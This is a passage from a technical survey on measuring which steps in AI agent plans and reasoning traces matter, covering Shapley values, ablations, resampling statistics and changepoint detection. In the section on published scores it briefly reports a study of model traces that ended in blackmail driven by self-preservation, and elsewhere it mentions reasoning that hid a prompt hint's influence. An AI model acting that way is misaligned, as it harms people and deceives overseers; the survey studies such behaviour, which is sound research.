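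If a model wrote the plan, an experimenter can also resample its steps. They keep the first three steps, have the planner write the rest many times, and run the agent on each version. Then they repeat this with the first four steps kept. The difference in success rate is the advantage of the fourth step. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a nested version of this method to train a planner that divides work among several models. The planner samples several ways to split a task and, for each split, several plans for how the models should collaborate, and the models carry out every plan. Each collaboration plan is scored by comparing its result with those of other plans for the same split, and each split is scored by the average result of its plans.

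A plan written by a person doesn't come with a distribution of alternative steps to sample from, so the experimenter has to choose what to compare each step with. The usual comparison is between the plan with the step and the plan without it. A language model can also write replacement steps, but the score then depends on what that model tends to write.

### Every subset of three skill files

*SkillShapley* measures how much each part of a skill file matters. A skill file is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of job. The study uses three skill files from a benchmark called SkillsBench. The researchers split each file by hand into blocks that make sense on their own, such as a decision rule, a code example or a list of common mistakes. They ran an agent with every possible subset of the blocks, always in the original order. In every run, they kept all supporting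 files and the header that lets the agent find the skill file.

| Task | Blocks | Subsets | Runs at three per subset | Limit for the adaptive method (subsets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 300 |
| Repairing a factory schedule | 9 | 512 | 1,536 | 243 |
| Parsing a dialogue into a graph | 11 | 2,048 | 6,144 | 363 |

The researchers tested each subset on the same three cases and used the share solved as its success rate. From these rates, they computed exact Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a block over every order in which the blocks can be added. They also computed leave-one-out scores and the success rate of each block on its own. These simpler scores produced many ties, while the Shapley values separated the blocks.

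Some ties were unavoidable. With three test cases, the success rate without a given block can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so at least three of ten blocks must have the same leave-one-out score. With ten blocks, each Shapley value combines 512 differences, so two blocks will rarely tie even if they are equally useful. If the blocks' effects added up, as the paper suggests they largely do, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values would be identical apart from random variation.

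Chance matters here because an agent's runs vary even at temperature 0, the setting *SkillShapley* used, which is meant to remove randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software-repair agents. In two of the runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in the Django web framework. The run that continued with "Let me search" later put its patch in the wrong place, while the one that continued with "Let me check" fixed the bug.

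If every run were as unpredictable as a coin toss, a Shapley value from nine blocks and three runs per subset would have a standard error of about 0.07. This is a worst case, because runs on many subsets will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. In that worst case, about 84% of the variance in a block's value would come from four subsets: the full file, the full file without the block, the block alone and the empty file. Repeating only the full file, the empty file, the nine single blocks and the nine files with one block missing would remove most of the noise with far fewer runs than repeating all 512 subsets.

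To check the rankings, the researchers removed the top-ranked blocks one after another and averaged the success rates of all subsets without them. Success fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with the two simpler scores, another method from game theory, or random removal. But this test favors Shapley values, because the first removal lowers the average most if the block has the largest average effect over all subsets, which is close to what a Shapley value measures. The test also appears to reuse the success rates used to calculate the scores. Removing blocks from the full file and running the agent again would be a more independent check, and leave-one-out scores might do better on it.

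### Choosing which subsets to run

The same paper proposes a way to estimate Shapley values from fewer subsets, called Boundary-Adaptive Edge Shapley. Running the agent with a new subset is expensive, but comparing it with earlier subsets costs almost nothing. Any two subsets that differ by one block give an estimate of that block's effect. The method therefore picks subsets that can be compared with many earlier ones:

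1. Run the empty file, the full file, each block alone, and the full file without each block.
2. Add subsets of intermediate size that differ by one block from many subsets already in the collection.
3. Group the observed effects by block $i$ and by the number $k$ of other blocks present. A group's priority is $\sqrt{\hat\sigma_{i,k}^2+\epsilon}\,/\sqrt{m_{i,k}+1}$, where $m_{i,k}$ is the number of effects in the group, $\hat\sigma_{i,k}^2$ is their variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
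4. Run the subset whose comparisons have the highest total priority, with extra weight for comparisons with low-scoring subsets. Update the groups and repeat until the uncertainty stops falling or the budget runs out.

The estimate for block $i$ is the average of its group means,

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\hat\mu_{i,k}.$$

In a pilot with ten blocks, the method's first stage produced 206 comparisons from 99 subsets. Adding blocks in random orders produced 130 comparisons from the same number of subsets, and only 115 of those comparisons were distinct. The full method also came closer to the exact Shapley values than four other estimators with the same budget. But it is biased because it samples some groups more than others by design, and the paper recommends it for ranking blocks rather than for estimating precise values. The exact Shapley values also contain the chance variation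 described above.

The budget of $3n^2$ subsets saves much more for long plans than for short ones. It covers 47% of all subsets for nine blocks and 18% for eleven. For twenty blocks, it would cover 1,200 out of about a million.

### What the valuable blocks have in common

In all three files, the high-value blocks tended to link a condition to an action the agent could take in response. One code block in the scheduling file, with a Shapley value of 0.1155, first tries to keep a job on its original machine. It considers other machines only if the job would start at least six time units late and the limit on machine changes allows a switch. In the offer-letter file, high-value blocks explained how to replace placeholders inside tables, headers and footers.

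Low-value blocks were often correct but gave the agent nothing to act on. One sentence in the offer-letter file attributes a problem to spell-checking, formatting changes or the internal structure of Word files. Its value is −0.0194, which is too close to zero to show that it did harm. The sentence also begins with "This happens", so it makes little sense in subsets that lack the text it refers to.

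Information can still be valuable if it changes the agent's next action. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied this with documents instead of instructions, removing one search result at a time from a search agent's runs and letting the agent continue. For a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one retrieved passage did not mention the party but named Linda Lingle, and the agent needed that name for its next search. Across 23,322 cases, a document's usefulness to a reader who saw only that document had almost no correlation with its effect on the agent's run (−0.026). Noise in the reruns may have weakened the measured correlation, but the example shows why testing an instruction on its own can miss its value.

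The pattern in the skill files is a plausible guide for writing instructions, though it comes from only three files and the researchers identified it after seeing the scores. They also warn that a high value may not mean a step is well designed, because in a workflow where each step needs the output of the one before, removing any middle step can make the whole run fail.

### Removing a phase from a repair plan

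Including a step in a plan can matter even if the agent often skips it. Liu and colleagues removed one phase at a time from the standard plan for SWE-agent and tested four models on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Without the instruction to reproduce the bug before patching it, all four models fixed fewer bugs, including DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped that phase even when told to do it. Removing the instruction to validate the patch hurt GPT-5 mini badly but DeepSeek-V3 only slightly.

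Liu and colleagues attribute this to the overall plan's influence on the agent's reasoning at each step. An agent that knows it should reproduce a bug might read the code more carefully even if it never writes the test. A simpler explanation is that the effect may come from the minority of runs in which the agent obeys the instruction. With the standard plan, GPT-5 mini did tend to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Success rates averaged over all the bugs can't separate the two explanations.

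Another possibility is that the agent takes a missing phase as a hint to skip it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that lacked only the reproduction phase. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. A step's leave-one-out score can therefore be larger than the benefit of the whole plan. If an agent fixes 40% of bugs with no plan, 44% with the full plan and 36% without the reproduction step, that step scores 8 percentage points, although the full plan adds only 4.

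Deleting text can also disrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to the text's content. After the reproduction phase was removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended runs early. Its large drop in success is therefore poor evidence about the value of reproducing bugs. One remedy is to replace the step with a placebo, which is neutral text of the same length. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists this among the ways to test which part of an agent's history caused its behavior, and it would work equally well for a plan.

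Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times to deal with run-to-run variation, and the results differed significantly between runs. They then repeated the comparisons using only the bugs that a model had fixed in all three runs or in none, which left 287 to 401 bugs depending on the model. They report that their findings held up.

This filter does not remove all the noise, because the total of 21,120 runs leaves only one run per bug for each altered plan. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of fixing a bug under either plan. It will fix the bug in all three standard runs 51% of the time, and the bug will then count as reliably fixed. But the single run with the altered plan will fail 20% of the time, and the change to the plan will appear to be the cause. With bugs that a model rarely fixes, a chance success in that single run can make the change appear to help. Running every version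 of the plan several times would avoid both errors.

### Effects that cancel across tasks

The scores in both studies are averages over tasks, so a step that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can score near zero. Liu and colleagues found that agents fixed some bugs only without the instruction to reproduce them. When given that instruction, the agents wrote faulty tests and then kept changing the patch to pass them.

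Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, looked for such reversals in a library of 103 short rules for an agent that operates simulated apps. They drew 12 random selections, each including any given rule with 40% probability, and ran every selection on the same 15 tasks. A rule's score on a task is the success rate of the selections that include it minus that of the selections that don't. Every run contributes to the scores of all the rules, so the experiment took only 180 runs.

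One rule required the agent to check that names in a note matched its contacts before requesting payments. The rule's average score was −0.03, but it scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that involved a single app. Scores for single tasks are very noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 0.29. With that much noise, a useless rule's scores on 15 tasks would typically span a range of about 1, so noise alone could explain why over 90% of the rules had a range above 0.40.

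The results on new tasks are more convincing. Wang and colleagues used the scores to predict which rules would hurt on each new task and left those out, which raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 7.5 percentage points. Leaving out the rules with the best predicted effects lowered it by 4.7 points. Some of the differences in the rules' effects between tasks must therefore have been real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting the tasks that a change newly solves separately from those it breaks, because the net change in success combines the two.

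### The cost of an experiment

Leave-one-out scores for an eight-step plan require running the full plan and eight versions that each omit one step. With ten tasks and five runs per task, that makes 9 × 10 × 5 = 450 runs. Exact Shapley values require all 256 subsets of the steps, or 12,800 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues collected runs that averaged about 426,000 tokens each. At that rate, the leave-one-out scores would take roughly 190 million tokens and the exact Shapley values roughly 5.5 billion.

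Every version should face the same tasks. If $X$ and $Y$ are the measured success rates of two versions, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Testing the plan with and without a step on the same tasks makes the difference in success rates less noisy, because easy tasks raise both rates and hard tasks lower both, which makes their covariance positive. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 30% on the other half, and removing a step lowers each of these rates by ten points. The standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points if each version of the plan gets its own ten random tasks, and about 8 if both get the same ten.

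Even then, a ten-point effect would be hard to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a comparison on shared tasks has an 80% chance of detecting as $z\,s_d/\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences between versions, and $z$ is about 2.8 for a test at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, the smallest detectable difference is about 22 percentage points. Testing eight steps at once requires a stricter significance level, which raises it to about 28.

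If the aim is to learn how a step works in general, adding tasks usually helps more than repeating runs on the same tasks. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each task's result, but only new tasks average out real differences in the step's effect between tasks. Extra runs of the full plan are also useful, because all eight leave-one-out scores depend on it. If its measured success rate is too high by chance, every step will look more useful than it is.

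### Restoring the environment

Runs are comparable only if they start from the same conditions. An agent that edits files, sends messages or places orders changes its environment, so a run with the next version of the plan might start with the bug already fixed or the order already placed. An experimenter testing a plan in the prompt can give each run a fresh copy of the starting environment, but to change a decision halfway through a run, as in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, they need the environment as it was at that moment.

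Researchers can recreate the state at a given step by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning, provided the environment responds as it did the first time. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to add corrective messages at every step except the last in 1,864 runs. This took about 82,000 continuations, and they describe the dataset as expensive to build.

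The alternative is to save a snapshot and restore it later. Resetting a code repository with the version-control system Git restores the files but not the running programs (*DeltaBox*, 2026), so a debugging session in progress would be lost. *Planarian* (2026) also saves state held outside the agent's machine. *RippleCP* (2026) saves files and the agent's visible history but not running programs, and took 9.7 seconds on average to restore a snapshot. Doing this 12,800 times would take about 34 hours of machine time, which an experimenter could spread over many machines.

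A snapshot can seem complete but omit state needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final outcomes matched in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem.

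Comparing success rates doesn't require an exact replay, as long as the restored environment can produce the same events with the same probabilities. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing the unaltered run from the restored state and comparing it with the original, to show how much changes without any intervention.

Restoring a state halfway through a run also changes what the experiment measures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite DoVer, a debugging method that edits an agent's plan at a saved point and resumes the run. If an experimenter removes an instruction there, everything the agent has already done because of it remains, so the experiment measures only the instruction's effect from that point on. Measuring its whole effect requires restarting from a point before the agent first saw it.

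## How many samples does a reliable map need?

Restoring the same starting state makes two batches of rollouts comparable, but every score is still an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. Two batches from the same prefix will usually differ a little. An importance map shows the scores of all the steps in one trace. It contains a hundred or more of these estimates, so some of its peaks may be due to chance.

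### The error in one comparison

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible rollouts from a prefix would end in a particular answer. If an experimenter samples $n$ of them, the estimate of $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Two separate batches have independent errors, so their variances add up. If the true share is $p_0$ just before a step and $p_1$ just after it, the standard error of the estimated difference is

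$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

The error is largest when both shares are near 50%, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2n}$. With 100 rollouts on each side, that is 7.1 percentage points. A test at the usual 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, or 13.9 points. A step with a true effect of exactly 13.9 points would pass only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect that the experiment reliably detects is therefore

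$$\delta\approx\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{2n}}\approx\frac{1.98}{\sqrt n}.$$

This gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.20 for the 100 rollouts on each side that Bogdan and colleagues used, and 0.28 for the 50 that Du and colleagues used. Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 392 rollouts on each side. These figures assume the worst case, where the answer's share is near 50%. If the share is near 10%, Du and colleagues calculate that 50 rollouts can detect an effect of about 0.17. Even so, a map with 50 or 100 rollouts per prefix can find steps that shift the outcome by thirty points, but it can't rank the steps that shift it by five or ten.

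### A hundred tests on one trace

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one in twenty steps that have no effect. In a trace of 144 sentences, that is about seven false alarms even if no sentence matters. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.58 standard errors, and the smallest effect that 100 rollouts can reliably detect from 0.20 to 0.31.

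The problem is much worse for the effects of one sentence on another. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so testing them all would produce about 500 false alarms. In the trace about page numbers, Bogdan and colleagues report that four earlier sentences had a "sizeable positive influence" on a later check, with effects of 0.06 to 0.12. All four are below 0.14, the effect a single test requires in the worst case. The effects of 0.25 to 0.43 elsewhere in the same trace are more credible. However, the published matrix shows only the 32 sentences with the largest total effects, and selecting the largest estimates favors those inflated by chance.

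### Why an estimated KL divergence is too high

An error in an estimated advantage can go either way, so errors tend to cancel when researchers average over many steps. An estimated KL divergence can't be negative, so its errors add up instead. For two similar distributions over $K$ answers,

$$D(\hat P\,\|\,\hat Q)\approx\frac12\sum_a\frac{\big(\hat P(a)-\hat Q(a)\big)^2}{P(a)},$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the estimates from the two batches. If the step has no effect, the squared difference for answer $a$ averages $2P(a)(1-P(a))/n$. Each answer then contributes $(1-P(a))/n$, and the sum over all the answers is

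$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat P\,\|\,\hat Q)\big]\approx\frac{K-1}{n}.$$

With 100 rollouts on each side, a step that does nothing has an average measured divergence of about 0.01 nats if there are two possible answers and 0.05 if there are six. A real shift from 45% to 55% has a divergence of only 0.02. Averaging over a thousand sentences makes the average more stable but doesn't remove this bias. The size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, has a similar bias. With the same number of rollouts, it averages up to 0.056 for steps that have no effect.

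Merging answers lowers the floor. A rerun of the *Thought Anchors* analysis, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, computes the divergence between accuracies, which leaves only two outcomes, correct and incorrect. This measure doesn't detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

Rare answers cause a separate problem. An answer with a true share of 2% is absent from about 13% of batches of 100 rollouts. If it is missing only from the batch after the step, the score depends heavily on the small number that the experimenter adds to every count to keep the score finite. Suppose the rare answer appears in 2 of 100 rollouts before the step and in none of 100 after it, and all the other rollouts give the same common answer. The same data then yield a score of 0.013 if the experimenter adds 1 to each count, 0.087 if they add 0.01, and 0.41 if they add a billionth.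 The difference of two rollouts could easily be due to chance.

### Published scores below the floor

The blackmail study's scores for self-preservation sentences (0.001 to 0.003) look surprisingly low compared with the floor. Macar and colleagues used six categories of response. If all six were common, sentences with no effect would score 0.05 on average, at least 16 times the published values. Keeping only the rollouts from which an idea has disappeared would raise the floor further.

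The paper doesn't give a smoothing constant, a correction for this bias or a rule for averaging over sentences, so more than one explanation is possible. Nearly all the rollouts may have ended in the same category, as mentioned earlier, which is plausible because all the original traces ended in blackmail. Or the researchers may have combined the rollouts for many sentences before computing a divergence. With 2,000 combined rollouts on each side, the floor for six categories is 0.0025, which is within the published range.

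If the outcome was nearly certain at most points, few sentences of any kind could have changed it, and a category might score low because its sentences tend to come after the decision. If the researchers combined rollouts, a sentence that encouraged blackmail in one trace could cancel out one that discouraged it in another. The study's code is public, so readers should be able to find out which explanation applies.

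An experimenter can measure the floor without running the model again. They pool the two batches of rollouts, split them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and compute the score. Repeating this a thousand times gives the scores the step would get if it had no effect, including the effects of smoothing. Subtracting the average of these scores from the step's actual score removes most of the bias, as long as the experimenter doesn't set negative results to zero.

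### What the meaning filter costs

Counterfactual importance discards rollouts that begin with a near-copy of the original sentence. If $m$ of the $n$ rollouts before the sentence remain, the floor for a sentence with no effect becomes

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right),$$

and the error in the difference between two proportions grows as well. With 100 rollouts on each side before filtering and six possible answers:

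| Rollouts left after the filter | Smallest effect reliably detected | Average KL with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Resampling discards the most attempts where the text is most predictable. If 98% of the replacements are near-copies, an experimenter needs 5,000 attempts to get 100 that differ. Most of these attempts can be short, because the experimenter can generate one new sentence, compare it with the original, and let the model continue only if the meaning is different. In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, a sentence averages only about 29 tokens.

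This bias doesn't explain their main finding. Resampling computations produced near-copies more often than resampling plans did, so computations had fewer rollouts left and a higher floor. Chance alone would have raised computations' scores more than plans' scores, yet plans scored higher.

### Neighboring scores share their errors

Because neighboring sentences share a batch of rollouts, an error in that batch affects both scores. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at three neighboring prefixes, but the batches show 46%, 60% and 46%. The first sentence appears to help by 14 points and the next one to hurt by 14. A reader might take this for a good idea followed by a mistake, even though neither sentence changed the success rate. With the KL divergence, both sentences would look important.

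If all the batches are equally noisy, the errors in neighboring advantages have a correlation of −0.5. Using separate batches for every comparison would remove this correlation but double the number of rollouts, without making any single score more precise.

Shared batches also help an experimenter measure the total effect of a passage as precisely as the effect of one sentence. When the experimenter adds up the advantages over ten sentences, the errors in the middle cancel, and only those at the two ends remain. This makes it easier to show that a passage changed the outcome than to show which sentence did.

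### The token cost of a full map

An average *Thought Anchors* trace has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If rollouts are about as long as the text they replace, a rollout from a random point averages about half the full length, or 2,104 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, one map takes 144 × 100 × 2,104 tokens, or about 30 million. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because longer traces have both more sentences and longer rollouts. Judging from the published confidence intervals, this could add up to about 15%. At 30 million tokens each, the 20 traces in the main experiment would have taken 600 million. Reading the prefixes adds only about 1% if the software processes each prefix once and reuses the result for all 100 rollouts.

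The smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it costs four times as much:

| Rollouts per prefix | Smallest effect, testing one sentence | Smallest effect, testing all 144 | Tokens for one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 15 million |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 30 million |
| 392 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 119 million |
| 980 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 297 million |

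Reliably finding every ten-point effect in one average trace would take about 300 million tokens, more than the roughly 190 million estimated earlier for the leave-one-out scores of an eight-step agent plan. Macar and colleagues call the computation required the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

### Pooling neighboring steps

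If most steps have no effect, the success rate stays constant between occasional jumps. All the batches between two jumps then measure the same rate, so an experimenter can combine them. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each provides 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a jump of 0.1 that a single batch would miss. The experimenter then has to find the jumps, which statisticians call changepoints. Bigelow and colleagues had used Bayesian changepoint detection on outcome distributions for single tokens. Du and colleagues apply the idea to whole reasoning steps and add strict checks on each jump.

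Their method divides the trace into segments, each with a constant success rate. If $k$ of the $N$ rollouts in a segment have the chosen outcome, the segment's cost is

$$-\left[k\ln\hat p+(N-k)\ln(1-\hat p)\right],\qquad \hat p=\frac{k}{N}.$$

A segment's score is lower when a single rate fits it well. Extra boundaries always improve the fit, so the method adds a penalty for each one. An algorithm called PELT finds the division with the lowest total score, including penalties.

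Suppose ten neighboring prefixes have 50 rollouts each, with 25 successes at each of the first five and 35 at each of the last five. Treating them as a single segment gives a negative log-likelihood of 336.5. Splitting them into two segments, with rates of 50% and 70%, lowers it to 326.0. This reduction of 10.5 is more than the penalty of 6 that Du and colleagues used for most of their data, so the method places a boundary in the middle. With only one prefix on each side, the reduction would be 2.1, so the method would not place a boundary.

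To set the penalty, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 traces with a constant success rate for each combination of model and problem set. They chose the smallest penalty that put a boundary in no more than 2% of these traces. Longer traces need a higher penalty because they offer more chances for a false boundary.

A boundary must then pass two more checks:

- **Size:** The change must meet the threshold for a consequential step (more than 0.1, with at least 95% probability), given the combined rollouts on both sides.
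- **Location:** The method moves the boundary along the trace and recalculates the cost. If another position fits nearly as well (within 2 units of cost), the method discards the boundary instead of guessing which step was responsible.

The example passes the size check because the probability that the change exceeds 0.1 is about 99%. It passes the location check because moving the boundary by one position raises the cost by about 3.5. In the real data, the algorithm found 17,310 boundaries for self-advantage. Of these, 10,061 passed the size check, and 7,563 also passed the location check. Du and colleagues analyze these 7,563 as the consequential steps.

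### How well the results replicate

Du and colleagues compared this method with testing each step separately, using simulated traces with a known jump or none. The separate tests also looked for changes larger than 0.1. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests removed most of the false alarms but also most of the real findings.

| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.20 | Finds a jump of 0.30 | False alarm in a flat trace |
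|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Separate tests, corrected | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

The simulations match the method's assumption that the success rate moves in jumps, so they favor it. To test it on real traces, Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 rollouts from every prefix into two halves, selected steps with one half, and checked them with the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected by the changepoint method passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those selected by separate tests. Effect sizes in the second half were 93% to 98% of the original for the changepoint method, but only 15% to 59% for separate tests. In the longest traces, the two halves agreed on the direction of the effects found by separate tests only about half the time, as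 expected by chance.

The highest scores in a map tend to shrink when they are measured again because of how they were selected. When an experimenter picks the largest of hundreds of noisy scores, they mostly belong to steps whose errors happened to raise them, and those errors don't recur in new rollouts. The same applies to any sentence a researcher picks from a map for having the highest score. New rollouts from just before and just after that sentence give an unbiased estimate of its effect, and this takes few rollouts compared with the map.

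Replication can be high even when the method assigns a change to the wrong step, because both halves come from the same prefixes of the same traces. If the success rate rises gradually and the method treats the rise as a jump, it will often make the same mistake with both halves.

### When the change is gradual

Gradual change is the method's main weakness. In simulations where the success rate rose steadily over five steps, the method labeled a single step consequential in 81% of traces. When the rise was spread over ten steps, it did so in 67%. All of these labels are wrong, because no single step was responsible for the rise.

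Du and colleagues estimate how often this could happen by looking for several small changes in a row in the same direction. They found this pattern in 4% to 13% of traces for self-advantage, depending on the model. It was most common with thinking mode on, where the traces are longest. The method also ignores changes that last only one step, because every segment needs at least two steps, but Du and colleagues found that such spikes were rare compared with consequential steps.

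These rates come from mathematics, and gradual change may be more common elsewhere. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint in the prompt drew the model toward a wrong answer, but the model's reasoning never attributed that answer to the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, added the first part of the reasoning trace after the question, and sampled 100 rollouts. As they repeated this with more of the trace, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. A method that looks for a decisive step suits such traces poorly. It would be better to report the change over a whole passage, which is no harder to measure than the change at one sentence.

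### Scanning first and refining later

Since most steps in a long trace change little, an experimenter can save rollouts by sampling only some prefixes at first. For a trace of 144 sentences, sampling about every eighth prefix takes 19 batches instead of 145. If the success rate differs between two neighboring batches, the experimenter samples the prefix halfway between them and continues with the half that contains the change. Three more batches narrow a jump down to one sentence. A trace with two jumps takes 25 batches, or 2,500 rollouts, about a sixth of what a full map needs.

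A scan can miss changes that cancel. If one sentence lowers the success rate by 30 points and another restores it before the next sampled prefix, the batches before and after the two sentences will look the same. This could happen in the trace about 66666, where the success rate declines steadily and then recovers suddenly.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, avoid the problem by looking for a change that can happen only once, when a trace with a wrong answer becomes unrecoverable. For each step, they take the highest success rate at that step or any later one. This number can fall along the trace but never rise. They count the trace as unrecoverable from the first step where the number is 0.1 or lower.

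They applied this to incorrect traces from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that had each made 144,000 attempts at mathematics problems. They merged short steps until each had at least 400 tokens. They ran eight rollouts at the start of each trace and at every second step, and later sampled some prefixes again with 16 rollouts. This comes to only six or seven rollouts per step, which made it feasible to label every incorrect trace.

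With so few rollouts, the labels are noisy. If the model succeeds 20% of the time from some prefix, eight rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time. Sixteen rollouts help only a little. One success in 16 is still below the threshold of 0.1, and the model gets at most one success about 14% of the time. Checking the later prefixes catches some of these errors. Subhnil and colleagues labeled some traces twice, in separate collections with different numbers of rollouts. Of 815 traces classed in one collection as becoming unrecoverable partway through, 84 were classed differently in the other, mostly as having no chance of success even at the start.

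They then tested a search that reads every second step and repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. It came within two steps of the labeled step in 80.4% of cases, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same stored rollouts that produced the labels, so the 80.4% measures how well it reproduces the labels, not how often it finds the true step.

### Putting rollouts where the outcome is uncertain

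An experimenter can also vary the number of rollouts per prefix. Outcomes at a 98% success rate have about a thirteenth of the variance of outcomes at a 50% rate, so measuring the rate with the same precision takes about a thirteenth as many rollouts. A sensible plan is to sample perhaps 20 rollouts from every prefix and use the rest of the budget on prefixes where the outcome is still uncertain.

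Researchers have developed this idea mainly for training. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes a shift from giving more rollouts to difficult problems toward giving them to particular steps within a problem. *TRACE* (2026) sends rollouts to the prompts and prefixes that it predicts will be most informative. In a comparison covering mathematics, question answering and the use of software tools, it produced better models than a method that branches from randomly chosen prefixes with the same budget. These results show that choosing prefixes well can improve training, but they don't measure how much it would improve an importance map. Macar and colleagues suggested that choosing prefixes well could let resampling use much less compute, but they did not test this.

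Choosing where to sample based on earlier results can produce false positives. If an experimenter adds ten rollouts at a time to each side of a step, up to 100 per side, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, a step with no effect will appear significant about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Fixing the number of rollouts in advance or checking the final result with a new batch avoids this.

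### One rollout per sentence

Some questions can be answered without measuring any single sentence precisely. Macar and colleagues wanted to know what kinds of statements lead a model to accept or reject a job candidate. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level job in information technology, based on the candidate's résumé. They used eight résumés on which the model's answer varied, each with four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. For every combination of résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and ran only one rollout from each sentence.

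A single rollout says almost nothing about the sentence it starts from. But models write similar sentences again and again, so Macar and colleagues sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning. The effect of a group $C$ is the average change in the probability of a "yes" over all the sentences $s_i$ in it:

$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})\,\big].$$

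Because the decision is yes or no, they could use this signed difference instead of a KL divergence. The difference averages zero for sentences that have no effect, so sampling noise doesn't create a positive floor.

To estimate the average effect of a kind of sentence, using many sentences with one rollout each is more efficient than using a few sentences with many rollouts, because similar sentences don't all have the same effect. Suppose their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 500 rollouts on each side of the comparison, the standard error of the average is at most 3.2 points for 500 sentences with one rollout each, but can reach 5.5 points for five sentences with 100 rollouts each. For traces as long as those in *Thought Anchors*, one rollout per sentence over 500 traces would take as much compute as five full maps. The result describes what a kind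 of sentence usually does, but can't explain the decision in any particular trace.

The published effects are small, mostly between one and three percentage points, and many are hard to distinguish from noise. If a kind of sentence appears once in each of the 2,000 traces for a résumé, the standard error is up to 1.6 points. With 32 groups, the largest measured effect would be about three points even if no group had any real effect. "Okay, let's see", which adds nothing to the evaluation, appears to lower the chance of an interview by 1.6 points for one résumé and raise it by 2.0 for another.

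A result is more convincing when it recurs across résumés, because Macar and colleagues grouped each résumé's sentences separately. For all eight résumés, the most favorable sentences include reminders that the question is only whether to interview the candidate. These reminders have effects of 1.2 to 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues suggest that they lower the model's standards because an interview is a smaller commitment than a job.

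## Can important steps be found without the sampling?

Even an importance map designed to limit sampling takes thousands of rollouts per trace, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which steps matter. One is to have a language model, called a judge, read the trace and rate its steps. Another is to train a model, called a critic, on scores from earlier rollouts. A third is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). A judge needs no rollouts, while critics and probes need labels from rollouts or some other experiment, but only for training.

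### Judges and critics that read the text

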